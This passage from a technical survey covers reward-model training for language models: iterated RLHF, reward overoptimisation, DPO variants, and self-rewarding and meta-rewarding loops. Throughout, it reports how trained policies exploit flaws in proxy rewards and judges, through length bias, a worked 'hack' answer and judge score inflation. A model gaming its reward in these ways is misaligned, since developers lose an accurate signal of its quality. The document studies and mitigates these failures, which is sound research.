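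New comparisons can also target a known fault. Meta's reward model scored English replies higher even when the user had written in Hindi. The team collected extra comparisons to correct this bias and added training examples from real failures. On a set of difficult cases, the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The team made both changes, so the result does not show how much correcting the reward model contributed.

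### A controlled test over four rounds

The company reports don't show which parts of the procedure matter. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) varied them one at a time, using the same kind of simulated labeller as Gao and colleagues. The gold evaluator was a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

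In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold evaluator marked the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy on these labels and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds and measured gold scores on 2,000 separate instructions. They repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

They varied three things that can carry over from one round to the next:

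- **Comparisons.** The new proxy could learn from the latest 1,000 comparisons, from all the comparisons so far, or from a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from every round.
- **Reward models.** The policy could train against the newest proxy alone, the average or the lowest of all the proxies' scores, or a single proxy made by averaging their parameters.
- **The policy's starting point.** Each round could begin from the original model, from the last round's policy, or from a blend of the last round's starting and final parameters.

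Pooling all the comparisons worked best, most clearly when the policy was between 50 and 200 nats from the original model. With a single round, gold scores collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats, and became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at large distances, however the researchers combined the comparisons. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

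Average scores also did not capture all of the remaining error. The researchers compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from the original model, and this divergence was fastest in the first round.

Part of the benefit of pooling may come from having more data. By round four, the pooled proxy had 4,000 comparisons, while the first-round proxy had only 1,000, which is fewer than Gao's proxies needed to do much better than chance. Wolf and colleagues did not test this by training a proxy on 4,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. The runs that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons and restarted from the original model allow a fairer test. They had as many labels and training steps as round one, but their comparisons came from a newer policy.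 They did much better than round one at large distances, which suggests that fresh answers help even without more data. However, this setup had only four seeds, fewer than the others.

Combining old and new reward models was less useful than pooling their comparisons. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging either the scores or the parameters did not clearly beat using the newest proxy alone. With the 160-million-parameter proxies, using the average or the lowest score came close to matching pooling by round four. Scoring every answer with several models also takes more computation and memory, whereas pooling only lengthens the reward model's training.

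Policies that restarted from the original model each round were the most reliable. Those that continued from the last round's policy overoptimised again in round two, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four, even though the proxy had been retrained. Blending parameters gave steady improvement on average, especially with the larger proxy, but it did not fix the runs that had overoptimised most severely.

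The experiment used small models and unusually clean labels. The gold evaluator's labels don't vary with fatigue or changing standards, and the same evaluator also measures the outcome. Output that benefits from a flaw in its judgment would therefore count as a success, like the copied sentences that Ziegler's labellers preferred. The experiment shows that retraining can bring a reward model closer to a fixed evaluator, but developers who use human labellers also have to consider whether the labellers' judgments are right.

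### Why the starting point matters

The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why continuing from a bad policy is risky. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then rescales. Suppose that each round of training reaches its exact optimum, π₁ in round one and π₂ in round two. Developers can keep the original model π₀ as the reference in round two, or measure the KL penalty from π₁, an option that Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, mention as a practical one. If round one used a reward r₁, and round two uses a new reward r₂ with π₁ as its reference, the result is

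π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) · exp(r₂(x, y)/β) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp((r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y))/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The rewards add up. The second reward model replaces the first in the software, but the first still shapes the policy through the reference. If round two uses π₀ as its reference instead, r₁ drops out.

Take three answers that the original model gives equally often, and set β to 1. In round one, the reward model scores a plain answer 0, a good answer 1 and a hack 2. New comparisons expose the hack, and the retrained model scores the same answers 0, 1 and −1. If training continues from the previous policy, the totals after round two are 0, 2 and 1. The optimal policies are:

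| Answer | Round one | Round two, restarted | Round two, continued | Round three, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.0% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Good | 24.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 90.9% |
| Hack | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 4.5% |

After the correction, the hack is still almost three times as common under the continued policy as under the restarted one. A third round with the corrected reward lowers the hack's total to zero, equal to the plain answer's, and reduces its share to 4.5%. A restarted policy would stay at 9.0% in round three because it would repeat the same optimization.

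When each round continues from the previous round's policy, several rounds with the same reward have the same optimum as one round with a weaker penalty. For example, three rounds at β = 1 match one round at β = 1/3. If the reward is right, the policy keeps improving, while a restarted policy can go only as far as a single round's penalty allows. Continuing also compounds errors that survive retraining. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.3 in four successive rounds at β = 1, the answer's odds against a correctly scored one rise by a factor of 3.3, compared with 1.35 after one round.

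This is an idealisation, and Wolf and colleagues do not derive it. Their KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001. At that weight, the exact optimum would put almost all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, but their training stopped well before that point. The formula also predicts recovery once the reward is correct, but the policies they continued training did not recover. One likely reason is that the formula never reduces an answer's probability to zero, so a later reward can raise it again, whereas a real policy learns only from answers it samples. If it has almost stopped writing good answers, a better reward model has few to reward. Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to a loss of variety after prolonged training.

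The formula also separates the effects of the reference and the starting parameters, which Wolf's experiment changed together. If every round reached its optimum, only the reference would affect the result. A policy could continue from last week's parameters, keep its penalty tied to the original model, and still end with the hack at 9.0%. Ziegler and colleagues used this arrangement, training one policy throughout and measuring its KL divergence from the original model. This saves computation, but variety the policy has already lost may be hard to recover.

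Most of the companies restarted the policy each round. Bai and colleagues trained a new policy for each round, and Meta went back to the base model for each version of *Llama 2*. Nie and colleagues started training from the same Llama 3.1 checkpoint, although their reference during reinforcement learning was a moving average of the initial and later checkpoints. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a model that operates computers, gives a similar reason for restarting supervised training from one fixed checkpoint, which is that improvements then carry over through selected data rather than "inherited optimization drift". The report does not test reward models, but its reasoning fits Wolf's result. Restarting discards the habits that the policy learned from earlier reward models, while the pooled comparisons keep the information from earlier rounds about which answers are good.

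### When retraining does not settle down

Repeated rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge, even with good labels. Wolf and colleagues describe a reward model as stable if retraining it on answers from a policy optimised against it would produce the same reward model. The standard proof that retraining reaches a stable reward model assumes that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the answers. Policy optimisation can violate this assumption, because under a weak KL penalty small changes in an answer's score cause large changes in its probability.

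Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that some loops of this kind fail. They study a method related to DPO in which each round's policy generates the answers for the next round and serves as its reference policy. They prove that, depending on the settings, the policy oscillates indefinitely, collapses onto a narrow set of answers, or remains stable.

Gauthier and colleagues identify another possible failure, in which retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploits. This can happen even when the labels are correct, because a reward model that is too simple to represent true quality everywhere fits best the kinds of answers that dominate its data. As the policy changes those answers, it also changes where the reward model is accurate. In their experiments with small networks, the failure was particularly likely when the reward model lacked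 the capacity to represent the true objective.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the problem to ordinary policy training ignoring how the policy's answers affect later reward models. Each answer earns a reward now, and if it enters the next set of comparisons, it also changes the next reward model. Accounting for this second effect would add a correction to each answer's score. Suppose the current model overrates an answer and the labels reveal its true quality. Generating that answer more often would give retraining more evidence against it and normally lower future scores, so the correction would be negative. Without the correction, training favors the overrated answer. Gauthier and colleagues add an approximate version of the correction to the policy's objective, and report that it prevented the collapse in simulations and in a language model with about one billion parameters. Their theory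 assumes that the reward model has a single best fit and nearly reaches it between policy updates, which is a strong assumption for a large neural network.

A cheaper approach is to refit the reward model without collecting new comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a method that reweights the original comparisons in rounds, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy is more likely to write. The researchers conclude, much as Munos and colleagues do, that more data alone cannot keep a reward model correct as the policy changes. In their experiments, the reweighted model became more accurate on the current policy's answers, and the policy reached a higher final reward than with standard PPO. Reweighting only makes better use of existing judgments, so if the policy learns a hack that appears in none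 of the original comparisons, developers still need someone to label it.

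## Direct preference optimisation with fixed pairs, fresh pairs and self-made pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model because the policy itself defines the reward. The reward therefore changes whenever the policy does. Whether that makes the method dynamic depends on where the pairs of answers come from and what labels them.

### How a policy comes to contain a reward

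Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues go the other way. They take the formula for the optimal policy, π_opt, and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting the policy being trained, π, in place of π_opt and inserting the result into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

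loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ), where r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Researchers call r̂ the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely than under the reference model, and negative for those it has made less likely.

In the earlier example with four answers, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 raised D's probability from 25% to about 91%. D's implicit reward is therefore 0.1 × log(0.91/0.25), or 0.13. The same calculation gives −0.17 for B and C and −0.47 for A. The original scores were 0.8 for D, 0.5 for B and C, and 0.2 for A, so each implicit reward is lower than the original score by 0.67, which is β log Z, and the differences between answers are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this form.

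At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. As in reward-model training, pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting.

### Fixed pairs

In ordinary, offline DPO, the pairs, their labels, the reference model and β stay the same throughout training, and only the implicit reward changes. An answer's implicit reward is the sum of one term per token. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked those terms during a training run and found that the tokens with the largest terms at early checkpoints overlapped only partly with the tokens that had the largest terms at the end.

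Offline DPO still counts as static here because its preference labels are fixed. Any reward model changes while it learns from comparisons, and DPO combines that learning with training the policy. The implicit reward never labels new answers, so its changes don't affect the data. If the labels favour long answers, they do so equally throughout training.

Two properties of the loss make long training on fixed pairs risky. First, the loss depends only on the gap in implicit reward between the two answers, so the policy can lower the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The freed probability goes to other answers, possibly including some that nobody has compared. Second, the loss has no natural stopping point. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) note in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that a pair with a single label pushes the difference in implicit reward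 towards infinity, because a wider gap always fits that label better.

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) took two models already trained with DPO and continued training them on a sample of the same pairs. They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, with a correction for the advantage of longer answers. The win rate of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 12.7% to 13.4% after one extra round, then fell to 5.0% after another. Over the same two rounds, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 18.2% to 20.2% and then to 21.0%.

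### Fresh pairs labelled by a frozen judge

In online DPO, the current policy writes new answers throughout training and a judge picks the better of each pair. If the judge is frozen, the reward is still static even though the answers change.

Results are mixed on whether the fresh answers help. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generators, online DPO beat offline DPO on all five measures of quality, by 3 to 19 percentage points. *CroCo* (2026) reports the opposite for a 9-billion-parameter language model on Danish tasks, where the same frozen reward model scored the answers in both versions. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept it there, while the score under online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting model's.

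The paper attributes this to a feedback loop. The policy shifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, those answers fill the next batch, and the reward model overrates them again. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives a related explanation for a similar result. Its annotator was a weak language model, and offline pairs worked better because they resembled the annotator's training data. Both explanations are consistent with the earlier finding that a reward model can be much less accurate on the policy's own answers than on other models'. Fresh answers are useful if the reward model or annotator can still rank them correctly.

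A policy can also get worse while a weak judge scores it higher. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained several small policies with online DPO and a range of frozen judges. When the judge was DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, the trained policies often won over 90% of comparisons with their starting versions, as scored by DeBERTa itself. But some of them lost more than ten points of accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Labelling only the most informative pairs prevented some collapses in a 2-billion-parameter model, but it did not raise win rates and made each update cycle about 20 times slower.

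### Accurate judges that train worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), is the most detailed study of frozen judges in online DPO. Its task was writing short stories, which no program can check for correctness.

The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This gold evaluator agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to label about 21,800 more pairs, then trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Answer-only judges learned by imitation to output just a verdict. Reasoning judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict and were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them when the verdict was right.

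Each policy then trained for about 460 steps. It wrote two stories per prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the researchers dropped the pair. Every ten steps, they collected stories for the gold evaluator to compare. They converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Ratings from separate tournaments are not comparable.

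Reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on fixed pairs of human-written stories at every size, but they usually trained worse policies. For each size, the table shows how far the best policy trained by an answer-only judge led the best one trained by a reasoning judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
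| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings. Their average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they do not cover variation between training runs. Each curve in the study is a single run.

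The 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge of the same size clearly overoptimised. In a separate tournament, its gold rating fell from a peak of 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971. A fall of 302 points means the gold evaluator would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. The final rating is noisy, since it was 577 ten steps earlier, but the overall decline is much larger than that 76-point change. The policy trained by the matching answer-only judge peaked at 961. Across all eight settings, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

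With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies began to get worse sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected where the gold score peaked, but they measured progress by KL divergence rather than steps. A larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

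Extra training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, yet the earlier version trained the better policy. A developer who updates a dynamic reward model therefore cannot assume that a judge with a higher score on a fixed test set will train a better policy. Using a larger judge was a more reliable way to improve the policy, and the 4-billion-parameter policy reached its highest rating with the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge.

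Raychev and colleagues point out that two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they make their mistakes on different pairs. They did not measure whether this explains their results. The experiment also does not show that reasoning caused the harm, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

The ranking of the two kinds depends heavily on the gold evaluator, an answer-only Qwen3 model that may share the answer-only judges' biases. It was trained on human-written stories, and nobody checked its ratings of the policies' stories against human readers' ratings. It also gave high ratings to repetitive work. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only version began with the same line. In a follow-up, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared the best versions' stories and chose the answer-only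 side in 42 of 80 cases (17 of 40 with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with the 14-billion-parameter ones), which is compatible with no difference between the two kinds.

This problem affects the evidence of overoptimisation less. The reasoning judge had learned to reproduce the gold evaluator's verdicts, but by the end of training the two ranked the policy's versions in opposite orders. The judge was therefore no longer doing what it had been trained to do, regardless of which ranking was better.

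### Pairs ranked by the policy itself

A policy trained with DPO can also rank its own new answers by their implicit reward. This requires only the probabilities of each answer under two versions of the model, without a separate judge or a prompt asking the model to grade itself. The reward is then dynamic, as in any self-improvement loop.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The implicit ones were usually less accurate, particularly on paraphrased or translated answers. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, which neither kind had trained on. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on wording, since raising the probability of one answer may not raise the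 probability of another with the same meaning, and may even lower it.

They also rule out a more obvious explanation, that a model must be able to write a good answer to recognise one. They trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked out the valid route 99.3% of the time, though the model never produced one itself. On the benchmark in *RMGAP* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4%, while several dedicated reward models of about that size scored between 62% and 70%. Those models had different training data, so this comparison is less controlled.

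The implicit reward does better on the policy's own answers. Chen and colleagues tested it on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, and it agreed with GPT-4o's preferences on 69.8% of them. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed on 65.6%. With 500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so only the gap between the implicit reward and the model trained on the same comparisons is clear.

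Their method, DICE, repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. Each answer gets its implicit reward, with the previous round's policy as the reference, minus a penalty for length.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a new pair.
4. The new pairs are mixed with pairs from the original dataset, half and half in the best-performing version.
5. DPO trains the current policy on the mixture, with a copy of that policy as the reference.

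Most of the gain comes from the length penalty. Without it, the winning answers in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. Chen and colleagues searched for the penalty that brought this difference closest to zero, and got it to −21 characters. In tests on Zephyr with self-made pairs only, one round without the penalty raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 13.3%, while one round with it raised the rate to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876 and the win rate to 14.4%.

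Mixing in the original pairs is meant to stop the policy from reinforcing its own mistakes. With the length penalty in place, it raised the win rate only from 18.9% to 19.0% in the first round, but an even mixture did best over two rounds. After the second round, Zephyr's win rate had reached 20.7%, and the Llama 3 model's had risen from 18.2% to 27.6%. Training on pairs made by prompting the same models to grade their own answers gave win rates of 14.1% and 21.8%, respectively. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

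Some of these gains may come from DICE moving the policies towards responses that GPT-4 models rate highly. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, the public dataset that the original pairs came from, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. However, scores also rose substantially on a second benchmark judged by a model from the French company Mistral, from 10.2% to 18.5% for Zephyr and from 22.3% to 39.1% for Llama 3.

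A simplified calculation shows how a policy can improve by following its own ranking. Suppose that a round of training reached its exact optimum under the implicit reward. The round would multiply each answer's probability by exp(r̂/β), which is the ratio by which the previous round changed it, and then rescale the probabilities. The new round would therefore repeat the previous round's change. In the four-answer example with β at 1, the first round takes D from 25% to 33% and A from 25% to 18%. A self-scored second round would take D to 42% and A to 13%, the same result as a single round with β at 0.5.

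That second round adds no new information about readers' preferences. The policy improves if D was ahead because it was better, but its answers get longer if D was ahead because of its length. DICE doesn't follow this calculation exactly, since it uses only the top and bottom of 16 answers, but the calculation helps explain why DICE needs the length penalty and the original pairs, which add something that the policy's own ranking lacks.

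*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the implicit reward to filter old pairs as well as to make new ones. The first round is ordinary DPO. Each later round calculates the margin of every original pair, which is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and keeps the 70% with the largest margins. The policy also generates several new answers to each prompt, and the best and worst by implicit reward form a new pair. The new pairs with the largest margins fill the remaining 30% of the training set. From the third round, the reward blends the latest round's change in log-probability (70% of the weight) with the previous round's (30%) to reduce the influence of any one round's quirks.

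SeRA has no explicit length penalty. In an analysis of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the policy's implicit reward correlated less with response length after filtering pairs by margin than after training on all the pairs or filtering by GPT-4's scores. The table shows each method's win rate against the model before preference training, as judged by Claude 3 on prompts from UltraFeedback's test set.

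| Method | TinyLlama 1.1B | Pythia 2.8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.8 | 57.5 | 65.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 64.4 | 65.9 | 81.8 |
| SeRA, same number of pairs | 73.1 | 71.7 | 84.4 |
| SeRA, 2.7 times as many pairs | 79.5 | 76.6 | 90.6 |

With equal numbers of pairs, SeRA's lead over iterative DPO shrinks from 8.7 points for the smallest model to 2.6 for the largest. On another set of prompts, the Mistral model did slightly better with iterative DPO than with SeRA. The result in the last row reflects both the method and much more training data.

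Ko and colleagues also compared SeRA with online DPO, which used a frozen 7-billion-parameter reward model. On Anthropic's public comparisons of assistant replies, online DPO had a win rate of 64.6%, filtering alone 65.4%, and filtering plus self-made pairs 66.1%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the corresponding figures were 59.5%, 61.0% and 62.7%. The self-made pairs helped on both datasets, but on the Anthropic data, filtering old pairs accounted for more of the gain over iterative DPO, which scored 63.0%. Training only on self-made pairs did worse than training on a mixture, and performance dipped when the self-made pairs reached three times the size of the original dataset.

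These averages may hide a drawback of the filter. The pairs with the smallest margins include every pair that the policy ranks in the opposite order to the label. Ordinary DPO learns most from these pairs, but SeRA is most likely to drop them. Dropping them helps when the label is wrong, and SeRA's lead over DPO grew when Ko and colleagues deliberately reversed 20% or 40% of the labels. When the policy is wrong, though, the filter removes the evidence against it. The original labels are an outside check in both DICE and SeRA, since neither method can rewrite them, but in SeRA the policy's own margins determine which labels are used for training.

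### When the preferences themselves change

Preference pairs can need updating because the policy's answers change, even when the standard for judging them stays the same. People's preferences can also change, through new information, a different mix of users or a shift in social attitudes. Ordinary DPO gives an outdated comparison the same weight as a new one and treats any contradiction between them as noise.

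Son and colleagues propose non-stationary DPO, which gives older comparisons less weight. If T is the present and t is the time of a comparison, the loss for that comparison becomes

loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison from the latest time step counts fully, one made 14 steps earlier counts about half, and one made 50 steps earlier counts 8%. With γ at 1 the method is ordinary DPO.

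They also prove a bound on the method's regret, which is how much less expected reward the trained policy earns, by today's standard, than the best available policy. The proof covers simplified policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to rescaling. Let n be the number of comparisons and B the total distance that the ideal parameters have moved over the period. With a suitable γ, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

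d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

For a given amount of drift, halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. Standard methods for fixed preferences need only four times as many, because their bounds shrink as n^(−1/2). The suitable value of γ is 1 − √(B/(dT)), so faster drift requires quicker forgetting. A developer would need to know B in advance to use this formula, and rarely would. In a small simulation with eight features and about 100 time steps, the formula gives roughly 0.94, but accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, so a rough guess may be enough.

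The language model experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and simulated the drift. One dataset moved gradually from the survey answers of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, and ordinary DPO with about 55%. Adding each comparison's date to the prompt made no meaningful difference. In other tests, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's preferences to another's. Non-stationary DPO's advantage reached about 20 points when most labels had changed and the switch was recent, because old comparisons then dominated the dataset. With no drift, the two methods performed equally well.

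All these figures measure how well the implicit reward predicts held-out comparisons, not how well the policy writes. Razin's results show that a model can be good at one and not the other. The drift was also artificial. In a real product, as Meta's monthly batches showed, it is hard to tell a change in preferences from a change in the answers, the users or the annotators.

The choice of γ also determines how much weight old data gets, and the evidence on whether to keep old data is mixed. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling the comparisons from every round, but their gold evaluator's preferences never changed. With γ at 0.95 and 100 time steps, the whole dataset carries only as much weight as 20 steps of fresh comparisons. Discounting old data this heavily is worthwhile if its labels are now wrong, but if they are still right, it loses examples that would help keep the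 policy from repeating earlier mistakes.

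## Self-rewarding models and reward models that label their own data

DICE and SeRA rank a policy's answers by the policy's own probabilities. A self-rewarding model instead grades its own answers in words, using a rubric in its prompt, and trains on those grades.

### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method at Meta in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, and human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. They first trained the model to imitate 3,200 top-ranked answers. They then had it grade other answers from the collection and kept its written assessments only where its scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings, which left 1,630 examples of grading.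 They trained the base model on both sets and called the result M1.

The judging prompt tells the model to award up to five points, one at a time, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The prompt's wording greatly affects how often the model agrees with people. Before any training on grading examples, the model using this prompt ordered 65.1% of pairs the same way people had, compared with only 26.6% using an earlier prompt that described the five grades as alternatives to choose between.

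Each round then has five steps:

1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, and the average is the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the updated model writes and grades the answers in the next round.

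M1 produced 3,964 pairs, which turned it into M2, and M2 produced 6,942 pairs, which turned it into M3.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Pairs ordered as people ordered them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

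The model's judging improved in both rounds, although neither included grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions in general, it also gets better at following the instruction to grade. But the two rounds together added 3 points on a test set of 541 examples, while the grading examples filtered by human rankings had already added 13.6. Without those examples, the model gave most answers a 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second.

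The win rates are harder to interpret because they aren't corrected for length, and the answers more than doubled in length. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves in a blind test, and later versions again did better against a baseline trained only to imitate the human answers. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little or not at all, which the researchers take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

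The researchers did not test keeping M1 as the judge while the policy changed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether updating the judge helped, or whether new answers and more training would have improved the policy as much with a frozen judge. The process also relied on an outside model. In each round, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare successive checkpoints and decided when to stop training based on the results.

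### Training the judge as well as the writer

In Yuan's loop, the judge improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step that trains the judge directly. In a third role, as meta-judge, the same model compares two of its own written judgments and picks the one that applied the marking scheme better.

The researchers started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, after training it on Yuan's grading examples. For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and graded each one 11 times. The judge was least sure about the answer whose 11 scores varied most, so the meta-judge compared that answer's judgments two at a time, in both orders. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings and made a DPO pair from the best and worst judgments. They trained the model on these pairs and on answer pairs in the first two rounds, and on answer pairs alone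 in the last two.

They also controlled length by choosing the shortest of the answers scoring close to the top as the preferred answer, and the longest of those close to the bottom as the rejected one. Their baseline was Yuan's method with the same length control. The win rates below are length-corrected win rates from AlpacaEval 2. Agreement means agreement with human rankings of Open Assistant answers.

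| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Win rate, meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Agreement, self-rewarding | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Agreement, meta-rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The baseline removes some of the doubts about Yuan's result. It gained ten points while its answers became only 3% longer, so length cannot explain all of the improvement from self-rewarding. Training the judge added another four points.

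The evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. Its agreement with people peaked after the second round and then fell back to its starting level. The researchers suspect distribution shift, since people wrote the test answers and the judge had mostly graded its own. They also compared the judge with GPT-4 on answers from the starting model. When each judge chose which answers were best and worst, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of the meta-rewarding model's choices after four rounds and 64.4% of the baseline's. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the meta-rewarding model matched 57.4% of the labels and the baseline matched 53.0%, but the sample is too small to establish a difference.

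The meta-judge also developed a bias toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those preferences raised the judge's average score from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7, leaving little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers attribute the limits on further progress to this saturation and to a growing preference for whichever judgment came first.

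Frozen reward models did about as well as the self-judge in one comparison and worse in another. SPPO, which uses a frozen reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data, reached 38.8% from the same Llama model. But when the researchers replaced the self-judge with Starling, a frozen 34-billion-parameter reward model, the first round reached 24.6%, compared with 27.9% with the self-judge. They suggest that Starling's preference for long answers may be the cause.

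### Separate reward models without new human labels

A developer can update a reward model that is separate from the policy without paying for new comparisons, if the labels come from another source. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes them from the order in which the policies were trained.

The method alternates between two steps, modelled on expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that repeatedly estimates a hidden quantity from the current model and refits the model to the estimate. Here the hidden quantity is the ideal distribution of answers. In the first step, the policy writes answers, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the best and worst. In the second, the old and new policies each answer a fresh set of prompts. The method always labels the new policy's answer as better, and the reward model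 trains on these pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The labels are right only if the policy improved, so Shi and colleagues add two safeguards. They keep the policy checkpoint that beats the old policy most often, and stop if none wins often enough. They also drop a pair if the current reward model scores the new answer below the old one by at least one standard deviation of its scores for the old policy's answers. If that standard deviation is 1 and the old answer scores 1.0, they drop the pair when the new answer scores −0.5. When it scores 0.6, they keep the pair and still label the new answer "better", because they want some mild disagreement to keep the reward model from overfitting.

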